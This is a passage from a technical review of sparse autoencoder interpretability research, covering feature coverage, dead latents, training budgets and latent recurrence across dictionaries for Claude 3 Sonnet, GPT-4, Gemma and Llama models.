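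This is the paper's most direct evidence that a model can know about something for which the dictionary has no latent. It is weaker evidence that the dictionary is missing features, because the model might not have a separate direction for each borough. It could represent some of them by combining more general features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. Also, a model uses all its layers to list boroughs, but the dictionary covers only the middle one.

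The Golden Gate Bridge shows what a joint description looks like in practice. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest latents in the widest dictionary were:

- one for the bridge itself
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages
- one for phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu

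Without the first of these latents, the others would still leave little doubt about which bridge the text refers to. Similarly, a combination of other latents may identify a borough that has no latent of its own.

The 60% could also be too low because the test includes only the five most active latents per concept. Templeton and colleagues note that the strongest latents on a prompt often respond to punctuation, syntax or single words. In another experiment, with the narrowest dictionary, they asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched latents off one at a time to see which ones the answer "Sacramento" depended on. The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effects, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation across the prompt. The borough test ranked latents on the last token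 alone, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a latent for a borough could exist and matter without reaching the top five.

The test could also overcount features, because a latent passes if its explanation names the borough, and nobody checked in this test whether it fires reliably whenever a text mentions the borough. The "starts with S" latent in Gemma, which fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", would have passed a test like this. Templeton and colleagues say they found this kind of reliability hard to measure in general because it is difficult to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept.

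### Which concepts get a latent

To study what decides whether a concept, such as a borough, gets its own latent, Templeton and colleagues examined 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose both common and rare concepts whose names are single words with few other common meanings. To estimate how often each concept appears in the SAE's training data, they searched a stand-in for that data for the concept's name with a space on either side. This miscounts some concepts, such as the element lead, which is spelled the same as a common verb.

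Elements that occurred often in the text almost always had a latent, while rare or absent elements did not. The other categories followed the same pattern, with roughly similar thresholds, and wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

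When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If *f* is the frequency of a concept per token and *A* is the number of alive latents, this means that

$$P(\text{the concept has its own latent}) \approx g(f \cdot A)$$

where *g* is an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale that passes one half when *f* × *A* is slightly below 1. For even odds, *A* therefore has to be about 1/*f*. The threshold was about one occurrence in a million tokens for the narrowest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 11.7 million for the widest, in each case with slightly rarer concepts still included.

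The concepts a dictionary reaches depend on its number of alive latents, *A*, rather than its total width. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, a concept that occurs once in 34 million tokens falls well short of the threshold on this curve, because its frequency *f* times *A* is only about 0.35. The product would be 1 if every latent were alive.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern may be related to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE learned features roughly in order of frequency, the rarest feature in a dictionary with ten times as many alive latents would be a tenth as frequent.

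Based on this relationship, Templeton and colleagues expect to need on the order of a billion alive latents for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, about 85 times as many as their widest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were still dead, the dictionary would need almost 2.9 billion latents in total.

The researchers reason that if a feature has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the amount of data needed is proportional to the number of features. Since the computing needed for training is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, it would grow with the square of the number of features. With the same share of dead latents, 85 times as many features would take 85 times as much data and about 7,000 times as much computing. Training 2.9 billion latents on the original amount of data would not be enough, because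 each rare concept would appear no more often than before.

These figures are an extrapolation. The three dictionaries cover an elevenfold range of alive latents, and a billion is 85 times the largest count. The test concepts also all had one-word names. Searching for a word can't measure how often sarcasm or a hidden motive appears, so the threshold may be quite different for abstract features.

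The researchers give two more caveats. First, a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of related latents, as in the New York example, so the threshold applies only to dedicated latents. Second, the SAEs were trained on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was usually rare for the model too. Sonnet may have no separate feature for an obscure element, or it may have one that appeared too rarely for the SAE to learn. Both would produce the same curve, and distinguishing them would require training an SAE on text in which a concept is much more or much less common than it was in Sonnet's training data.

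At this threshold, the sample of 10 million tokens is also so small that some working latents can look dead. If occurrences are independent, a latent that fires only on a name that occurs once per 11.7 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in the sample. Mistaking a working latent for a dead one is less likely for most latents for people and places, because they also fire on descriptions and related subjects.

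### The unknown total

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all of Sonnet's features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. They considered this impractical and hoped for more efficient methods, such as SAEs that use only some of their parts for each token or that learn a rare feature from fewer examples.

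*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no estimate of the total number of features and no way to tell whether all of them have been found. It also questions whether this is the right way to think about the problem. Ronge and colleagues point to the same gap, noting that the paper does not say precisely what a complete set of features would be.

Without such an account, "orders of magnitude short" is more a judgement that the count is too low than a measurement of the shortfall. The borough test and the frequency threshold make it plausible that a larger dictionary would have latents for many more concepts. But how many are missing depends on whether the eleven San Francisco latents count as eleven features or as one feature described in more detail.

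Ronge and colleagues raise the related difficulty that nothing limits how similar two latents may be, so a dictionary can contain latents that each make sense alone but have no clear boundary between them. Likely examples appear in Templeton and colleagues' appendix of latents that could be relevant to safety. It lists latents from the widest dictionary for "Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons", for mentions of biological weapons and bioterrorism, and for discussion of the threat of biological weapons. It also lists two for modifying viruses to spread more easily. These latents may differ in ways that the short descriptions don't convey, but counting entries would give a higher number than counting subjects.

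### Whether latents recur at a greater width

If a dictionary is an inventory of a model's features, a wider dictionary should keep most of a narrower one's entries, perhaps in a more detailed form. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI (2024) quickly checked this using the appendix of safety-relevant latents, which lists 22 latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary and 68 from the 34-million-latent one.

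AIZI looked in the 34-million-latent dictionary for a latent related to each of the 22 descriptions, and found one for seven of them. AIZI paired "Discussion of biological weapons / warfare" with the latent for biological weapons, viruses and bioweapons, and "Villainous plots to take over the world" with the latent for expressions of a desire to seize power. The 15 without a match included steps in building a nuclear weapon, political revolution, betrayal, and spying on someone without their knowledge.

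AIZI took the recurrence rate of less than a third as evidence that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. If so, whether an SAE finds a particular important feature might depend on its random seed, or SAEs might even be biased against finding it.

The tally can't support this conclusion, mainly because the matches could come only from a tiny part of the dictionary. All seven are in the appendix, whose 68 entries are about six in every million of the dictionary's alive latents. The researchers found the latents in their paper mostly by writing prompts about a subject and seeing which latents fired, and nothing suggests that they repeated each search in both dictionaries. A latent for building nuclear weapons could easily exist among the other 11.7 million. The appendix's situational awareness category has five latents from the narrowest dictionary and none from the widest, and these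 five make up a third of the failures.

The matching also leaves much room for judgement, because AIZI compared short descriptions, most of them written by Claude, rather than the latents' directions or the texts on which they fire. AIZI found no match for "Descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks", although the appendix lists a latent for the contents of scam and spam emails, which a more generous reader might accept. A stricter reader might reject the match between "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" and people who deceive others. Splitting makes matching harder still, since a broad latent may have no single counterpart in the larger dictionary even if several narrower latents cover all its cases.

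The tally also doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. It compares one run at each of two widths, so a real difference could come from the width, the amount of training, the seed or some combination of these.

The question behind the check is still a good one. AIZI asks how likely an SAE is to have a latent for a given important feature. Templeton and colleagues mostly measured whether a latent's subject is present when the latent fires, and their borough test is the closest the paper comes to an answer. A sounder version of the tally would start from all the alive latents of the narrowest dictionary, or a random sample of them. It would search the whole widest dictionary for latents with similar directions and firing patterns, and compare the result with a second run at the same width.

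## GPT-4 at 16 million latents, with dead latents and training to convergence

Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens and a procedure designed to keep latents alive. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with 65% in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

An experiment on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, shows the effect of the training procedure more directly. The team trained dictionaries with 2 million latents, 32 of them active per token, with and without two measures against dead latents. Without either measure, up to 90% of the latents died, leaving about 200,000 alive. With the stronger measure, almost all were alive at the end of training. These runs used the same model, layer and width, so the nearly tenfold difference in the number of live latents came from the training procedure alone.

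### Two measures against dead latents

If a latent doesn't fire on a token, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and its weights get no gradient from the ordinary loss. A latent that never fires therefore stays dead unless something else in the autoencoder changes.

The first measure is to initialize each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, which Gao and colleagues draw at random. The encoder matrix therefore starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix, up to scale, though the two can diverge during training. If the starting directions were unrelated, a latent would respond to one direction in the activation and add another to the reconstruction, so its first firings would mostly make the reconstruction worse. This may be why the matched start helps.

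The second measure is an additional loss called AuxK, which works in four steps:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for a set number of training tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the error it leaves, **e** = **x** − **x̂**.
3. Take the flagged latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, and use their decoder directions to build a reconstruction **ê** of that error.
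4. Add the squared difference between **e** and **ê** to the main loss, with a small weight, typically 1/32.

An extra loss gives dead latents a training signal, which moves them towards whatever the live latents fail to reconstruct. Once their values are high enough, they start to fire normally. The extra loss increases computation by only about 10%.

AuxK also affects how rarely a latent can fire. A latent that correctly responds to something found once in 50 million tokens would be flagged as dead for most of the run, and the extra loss would keep training it to fit other errors. Gao and colleagues describe one firing in 10 million tokens as in some sense the minimum frequency under their settings, although the small weight on the extra loss may allow rarer latents. Templeton and colleagues wanted latents for concepts that occur once in a billion tokens. To get these with AuxK, researchers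 would probably have to raise the threshold for flagging a latent as dead.

Other measures besides these two also work. The L1 autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison also had few dead latents, and for GPT-2 small they used resampling, which restarts dead latents with new weights several times during a run. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that lower learning rates led to fewer dead latents.

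### Why the alive counts do not rank GPT-4 and Sonnet

The GPT-4 dictionary has about 15 million alive latents, compared with about 11.7 million in the widest Sonnet dictionary. This doesn't show that GPT-4 has more features, because the difference is less than a third and the training procedure changed the count for GPT-2 small by far more. The dictionary size also capped the GPT-4 count at 16 million, however many features the model has.

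Templeton and colleagues also used an earlier layer, halfway through Sonnet, while the OpenAI team used one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The OpenAI team showed GPT-4 only 64 tokens of text at a time and acknowledges that longer texts might have produced more of the model's interesting behaviour.

Gao and colleagues made a fairer comparison between models by training autoencoders on a series of models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, always with 32 active latents. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. This suggests that larger models have more structure to describe, but a comparison of errors doesn't give a feature count for any of the models.

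A high share of alive latents is also weak evidence of their quality. Among the most active latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries, the team often found pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. The less active latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable and probably served to cancel the other's mistaken firings. Such a latent is alive and may improve the reconstruction, but it doesn't represent a feature. Many latents, especially those for GPT-4, fired on texts with no single clear theme.

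### Latents that are dead before training

The same training procedure can produce very different shares of dead latents on different models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper traces the difference to the average activation.

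In some layers, a few of the numbers in an activation are large and nearly the same for every input. Suppose one of them is always about 1,000, and the activation's other numbers vary around zero by about 1. If a latent's encoder weight for the large number happens to start at +0.01, that number contributes +10 on every input, and the latent always has a high value. If the weight starts at −0.01, the number contributes −10, and the latent never fires.

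More generally, let **μ** be the average activation and **w** the encoder weights of a latent. Before the autoencoder switches off weak entries, the latent's value is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first part is the same for every input and the second varies. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size with

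$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert}$$

where **σ** lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation. At a γ of 15, roughly that of AlphaFold3, the average activation is 15 times as long as the vector of standard deviations.

A latent can die in two ways. Its constant part can be so negative that no input brings the latent's value above zero, which can happen in any SAE that sets negative values to zero. The second way is specific to TopK, although other designs have similar effects. The latent's value may be positive, but *k* other latents with larger constant parts always rank above it.

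For random starting weights, Simon and colleagues derive the expected share of dead latents from γ:

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *C* depends only on the number of test inputs and is 4.26 for 100,000 of them. The term $t_k$ is the number of standard deviations above average that a latent's constant part needs to be among the top *k* of *M*. The second formula also covers latents that are never positive, and it is accurate only when γ is above about 3. For 8,192 latents and a *k* of 64, the formulas give these values:

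| γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

Simon and colleagues tested the relationship by ranking 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genome models by γ and by the share of latents dead at the start. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.82 for the first route and 0.89 for the second. The first formula somewhat overestimates how many latents are dead in layers with occasional extreme activations, because a single extreme input can make a latent fire.

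### Outliers and width

The evidence on width is narrower. For the 454 layers, the default dictionary had 8,192 latents. Simon and colleagues varied the width only on synthetic activations, from 10 to 100 times the activation's dimension, and measured dead latents before any training. The share of dead latents rose with γ at every width and *k* they tested. They did not test whether this holds after training, or in dictionaries with millions of latents, like those for Sonnet and GPT-4.

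According to the formulas, a wider dictionary should start with a larger share of dead latents. Width does not appear in the first formula, but at a fixed *k* a wider dictionary has a higher $t_k$, so a larger share of its latents never reaches the top *k*. With a γ of 4 and a *k* of 64, about 720 of 8,192 latents can fire at the start, compared with about 1,700 of 131,072. The larger dictionary is 16 times as wide but has only about 2.3 times as many latents that start alive.

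### Why the auxiliary loss is not always enough

How training revives latents depends on why they are dead. In the synthetic runs, latents that were merely outranked usually began firing within about 200,000 steps, because the live latents above them shrank. Latents with permanently negative values could recover only through the autoencoder's bias, a learned vector that these SAEs subtract from every activation before encoding. If the bias equals **μ**, the subtraction removes the constant part.

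The bias approaches **μ** slowly because live latents learn to reproduce the average activation first, since a small change in their weights has a large effect when the input is large. This removes most of the error that would otherwise move the bias. When γ was 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to **μ** within 200,000 steps. When γ was 30 or more, it covered only 50 to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead.

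AuxK doesn't solve this problem because it sets negative values to zero before it reconstructs the error, so a latent whose value is always negative contributes nothing to that reconstruction and gets no signal from it. AuxK does prevent many of the later deaths that occur when live latents shrink and some fall below zero. This makes a large difference at moderate γ. At high γ, most of the dead latents had negative values from the beginning, and in the worst models AuxK still left at least 75% of latents dead.

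A simple fix is to start the bias at the centre of the activations. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with a centred bias. Among the layers chosen to represent each model, the only exception was the one from the genome model Evo1, where 58% of latents remained dead after training even with centring. This is because only 4 of that layer's 4,096 principal components (directions of variation) hold 99% of the variance, and latents that don't point along one of these 4 are always outranked. Rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in every direction eliminated the dead latents here too.

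The centred dictionaries for ESM3 also found more concepts. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts had a latent that detected them well. A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents covered 100 concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary with 8,192 latents. The smaller dictionary covered more because its training started from a better point.

Gao and colleagues also initialised their bias at the centre of a sample of activations, a third way their procedure helps latents survive. According to Simon and colleagues, Anthropic did this in 2023 but left it out of later releases. That omission doesn't show that outliers caused the dead latents in the Sonnet dictionaries. Simon and colleagues could train a dictionary without dead latents for every language model they tested, but these dictionaries were far narrower than Sonnet's. They also called a latent dead if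 it did not fire on 100,000 examples, a hundredth of the sample used for Sonnet and GPT-4, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

### Two places to stop training

Latents that stay alive may still not have finished learning. Gao and colleagues compared two rules for when to stop training. The first, which Templeton and colleagues used, is to aim for the lowest loss the available compute allows. The second is to train an autoencoder of each width to convergence, when more training would hardly lower the loss.

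The first rule comes from language models, where people use the predictions and the loss measures how good they are. With an SAE, people use the latents and mostly discard the reconstructions, so Gao and colleagues call the first rule "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. In practice, they recommend a training budget between those of the two rules, because training to full convergence takes a lot of compute.

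They also measured how many tokens convergence takes. For a dictionary with *M* latents, the number grew roughly as

$$T \propto M^{0.6} \ \text{for GPT-2 small}, \qquad T \propto M^{0.65} \ \text{for GPT-4}$$

Doubling the width of a GPT-4 dictionary therefore takes about 1.57 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per latent falls by about a fifth.

The number of training tokens *T* can't keep growing only as $M^{0.65}$ indefinitely, where *M* is the number of latents. In a TopK autoencoder, the main loss trains only the *k* latents that fire on a token, so the average latent gets *kT*/*M* training examples. With this scaling, that average shrinks as $M^{-0.35}$. A dictionary a thousand times as wide would give each latent about one eleventh as many examples, and at some width the average would fall below one. To keep it constant, *T* would have to grow in proportion to *M*.

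Gao and colleagues note that, with their starting weights, an infinitely wide TopK autoencoder is already optimal before training, so the true exponent could stay very slightly below 1. They don't expect this to matter at realistic widths.

The team ran out of compute before the dictionary with 16 million latents converged. Useful latents can appear late in training. For each of 61 yes-or-no properties of text, such as whether a review is positive, the team looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Good predictors began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run. If training had stopped at 5 billion, few of the 16 million latents would have been good detectors for these properties.

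### The Gemma Scope schedule

As a rough check on other dictionaries, the table applies the exponent of 0.65 to the token budgets that Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope, assuming that 4 billion tokens were just enough for 16,384 latents.

| Width | Tokens used | Tokens implied | Used as a share of implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 100% |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 6.3 billion | 127% |
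| 65,536 | 8 billion | 9.8 billion | 81% |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 15.5 billion | 52% |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 24 billion | 33% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 38 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 60 billion | 27% |

By this estimate, the SAEs with a million latents had about a quarter of the tokens they needed, and those with 524,288 latents had even less. With the lower GPT-2 exponent, the million-latent SAEs would still need 49 billion tokens, and they would need 256 billion if the requirement grew in proportion to width.

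The calculation's most important assumption is that the narrowest SAEs had only just converged. If they had converged after 2 billion tokens, all the token requirements would be half as large, and a million latents would need 30 billion tokens. 16 billion tokens would be enough for a million latents only if the narrowest SAEs had converged after about 1.1 billion.

The estimate of 60 billion tokens also applies an exponent from one layer of GPT-4 to other layers of other models. In GPT-2 small, earlier layers took noticeably more tokens to converge, so at least the starting requirement varies with depth. The training methods differ too. Gao and colleagues used TopK and lowered the learning rate as the width grew, while Gemma Scope used JumpReLU and the same learning rate at every width. The learning rate affects how many tokens convergence takes. Even for GPT-4, Gao and colleagues describe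 the individual fits as noisy. So 60 billion is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it shows that 16 billion tokens could well be too few.

Lieberum and colleagues released a set of SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents so that others could study feature splitting. All those with 32,768 or more latents were trained on 8 billion tokens, so the training budget per latent falls from about 244,000 tokens to about 15,000 as width increases. If a subject has no latent in the widest SAEs, too little training could be the reason. Latents in the wider SAEs fired less often, as one would expect from splitting, but latents that rarely fire also get fewer examples to learn from.

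In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs for five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At selected layers, the SAEs have about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or 1 million latents. With the same exponent, SAEs with 256,000 latents need about 6 times as many training tokens as those with 16,000, and SAEs with 1 million need about 15 times as many. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the earlier training method. If that includes the token schedule, the widest SAEs also needed nearly four times as many tokens as they got.

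However, the exponent may fit these SAEs less well. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, their training used a version of the Matryoshka loss. Latents in the smaller, nested dictionaries contribute to several reconstructions, so they may converge sooner than the rest.

Dictionaries trained only to compare methods can have much smaller budgets. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka baselines on Gemma 2 2B with about 50 million tokens each, in a comparison that extends to 524,288 latents. At that width, the budget is about 95 tokens per latent and less than 1% of Gemma Scope's, which itself looks too small. These baselines may be adequate for comparing methods on an equal budget, but we would learn very little about Gemma from counting their latents.

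### What the loss can reveal about width

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of the GPT-4 dictionaries at convergence. The loss *L* here is the share of the variance that the reconstruction misses, or one minus the explained variance. With rounded coefficients, it is

$$L(M,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,M^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second depends only on *k* and is called the irreducible loss, because no increase in width removes it. The formula applies only when *k* is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation, as otherwise reconstruction becomes trivial. It gives these values:

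| Width | Loss with *k* = 32 | Loss with *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

This formula doesn't identify a correct width. Each doubling of the width lowers the first term by the same percentage, about 11% with 32 active latents and 14% with 128, so a dictionary that had just reached the number of features in the layer would not stand out on the curve. Using more active latents can also lower the loss without widening the dictionary. The narrowest dictionary in the table has a lower loss with 128 active latents than one eight times as wide has with 32.

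Part of the gain from extra width comes from having more latents to choose from, not from finding features, because the choice of which latents are active itself carries information. Picking 32 latents from a million instead of from 131,072 can convey about 96 more bits per token. Gao and colleagues likewise say that comparing the loss across widths isn't fair, because a wider dictionary can reach a low loss more easily.

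A lower loss does not necessarily mean a more accurate feature count. An unlimited dictionary with one active latent per token would reconstruct perfectly but have no structure, and counting its latents would give the model infinitely many features.

This case also conflicts with the fitted formula, which gives a loss of at least 0.27 for *k* = 1 at any width. For this reason, Gao and colleagues had expected the formula to need no irreducible term, but it fitted much better with one. They suspect that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can describe only very inefficiently.

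To test how such noise behaves, they trained autoencoders on random numbers with as many dimensions as a GPT-2 small activation. The loss fell as $M^{-0.04}$, compared with about $M^{-0.26}$ for real activations. At these rates, halving the loss requires a dictionary about 14 times as wide for GPT-2 and about 34 million times as wide for noise. The loss from noise would therefore look constant over the widths anyone can train. If this explanation is right, the irreducible term isn't a count of missing features, and some of the latents in a very wide dictionary may describe noise.

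The irreducible term is also hard to measure. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs in *The Geometric Wall*, but could estimate the term at only a few of the 68 layers because most layers have just two widths. If the widest SAEs at those few layers are undertrained, their loss is higher than it would be at convergence, which could make the estimated term too large.

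There is still some evidence that wider dictionaries are better in ways that matter. In GPT-2 small, the best single latent for each of the 61 properties generally predicted it more accurately as the width grew, and simple text patterns explained the latents' firing better. But a wider dictionary also has more latents to choose from, so the first result would probably improve a little even if the added latents were no better. The researchers also wrote the list of properties themselves, so success on it shows that a dictionary contains latents for some of the things people thought to look for, but gives little evidence of how many other features the model has.

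## The same width trained on different amounts of data and from different seeds

A wider dictionary usually gets less training per latent, so comparing widths mixes the effect of width with the effect of training. Several recent studies keep the width fixed and change only the amount of training data or the random seed. If a dictionary were an inventory of the model's features, two well-trained runs at the same width should contain nearly the same latents.

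### Fresh and repeated activations

A training budget of 1.28 billion activations can mean 1.28 billion different activations, or 10 million shown 128 times each. Repeating activations saves storage. Koriagin and colleagues put one activation of Llama-3.1 8B at 8 KiB, so storing 1.28 billion different ones takes about 9.5 TiB.

Repeats can't supply a feature that the stored set lacks. If a feature occurs at a token with probability *p* and activations are independent, each activation lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *U* unique activations lack it is

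$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

The approximation works when *p* is small, and *pU* is the expected number of examples. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, this gives:

| Unique activations | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.4 | 67% |
| 160 million | 1.6 | 20% |
| 320 million | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1.28 billion | 12.8 | about 3 in a million |

The chance that the dictionary lacks the feature is probably higher, since one example is unlikely to be enough to learn a direction. If researchers train the autoencoder on 320 million activations four times each, the feature appears about 13 times, as it would in 1.28 billion different activations. But those 13 examples come from only about three activations, and the autoencoder may not be able to separate the feature from whatever else those three have in common.

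Koriagin and colleagues caution that real activations aren't independent. This can make a feature much more likely to be missing from the training data, because a rare subject tends to come up many times in one document and not at all in most others. If the feature always occurred in runs of ten tokens, 320 million activations would contain 0.32 runs on average, and the chance of no example would be about 73% instead of 4%.

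### How much variety reconstruction needs

To separate the effect of data variety from that of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, all with 32 active latents per token. They combined four widths with training budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations. For each combination, they tried eight sizes of stored activation set, from the whole budget down to 1/128 of it. They considered a set large enough if the SAE trained on it had an explained variance (EV) within 0.005 of the best for that width and budget.

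Every width had a lower EV when the training set was very small. With a million unique activations repeated to fill a budget of 128 million, the EV was 0.580 for 16,000 latents, 0.587 for 32,000 and 0.586 for 64,000, so quadrupling the number of latents barely raised EV. When all 128 million activations were unique, the same widths reached 0.639, 0.661 and 0.665.

| Width | Smallest sufficient set, budget 1.28 billion | Best EV, budget 640 million | Best EV, budget 1.28 billion |
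|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 0.652 | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 0.680 | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 0.711 | 0.720 |

The sufficient set doubles with the width, at about 1,200 unique activations per latent. The tested sizes also double at each step, so the real relationship may be less exact. At the same ratio, the widest Sonnet dictionary, with 34 million latents, would need about 41 billion unique activations, but this extrapolates far beyond the widths tested.

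Doubling the training budget hardly helped the two narrowest dictionaries, but the widest, with 128,000 latents, still improved from 0.711 to 0.720. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that 0.711 reflected incomplete training rather than the limit of that width. Comparing widths at 640 million activations would therefore underestimate the widest dictionary.

Rare features barely affect the EV, just as they barely affect the loss. Even if a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens accounted for all the variance at those tokens, losing it would lower the EV by only about one hundred-millionth. About 500,000 such features would have to be missing to lower it by 0.005. The test set had a million tokens, so it had only a 1% chance of containing any particular one of them. This matters much more for dictionaries with tens of millions of latents. It hardly matters for one with 32,000, which would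 have no latents for features this rare if the frequency threshold found for Claude 3 Sonnet applied to it.

### The fitted law

Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula to the 96 results. It first converts a stored set of *U* activations and a training budget of *N* into an effective number of activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

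*R* is the number of passes after the first one. Each pass adds less than the one before, and *R*\* sets how quickly the benefit fades. While *R* is much smaller than *R*\*, repeats are worth almost as much as fresh activations. With many more passes, the effective number levels off at *U*(1 + *R*\*). The EV of a dictionary with *M* latents is then

$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A\,M^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

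where the second term is the loss from limited width and the third is the loss from limited data. In the fit, *R*\* shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, by about 31% for each doubling.

The published coefficients match the measured EVs if *M* is in thousands and *N* in millions. In these units, *R*\* is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000. Training on the same 10 million activations 128 times is equivalent to training on about 250 million fresh activations for the smaller dictionary and about 90 million for the larger one.

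None of these quantities is a number of features. The effective number of activations discounts repetition. $E_\infty$, at 0.760, is an extrapolated limit on the EV with 32 active latents, and the best dictionary in the experiment reached 0.720. The fit's typical error is 0.0048, about as large as the tolerance that defines a sufficient set. The fitted law gave the same set size as the measurements in six of the twelve combinations and the next larger size in the other six.

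Koriagin and colleagues also fitted the law to the three narrower widths and used it to predict the widest. This worked at 1.28 billion activations but less well at the smaller budgets, where the widest dictionary was undertrained. So the law is less reliable for the undertrained dictionaries whose missing latents are hardest to interpret. Each of the 96 results comes from a single run, so the experiment doesn't show how much the EV would change with another seed.

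### Which latents a smaller budget recovers

Two dictionaries can have the same EV and still contain different latents. To test this, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations and looked for the latents of the 500-million run in the SAEs trained on less data.

They used each selected activation once, so the training budget and the number of unique activations shrank together. They also report the same number of optimisation steps at every budget, which is hard to reconcile with using each activation once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of less varied data and less training in the smaller runs.

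To compare two dictionaries, Ghosh and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one with exactly one latent in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as strictly matched if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

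| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner in both pairings | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million run. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored only 0.007 below the reference on average. Training on 5 million activations would look nearly sufficient from reconstruction alone, even though about 98% of the latents had no strict match.

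Many unmatched latents had a rough counterpart. For a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B with 50 million activations, 18% of latents matched at a similarity cut-off of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. But rough counterparts can respond to quite different content. In one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

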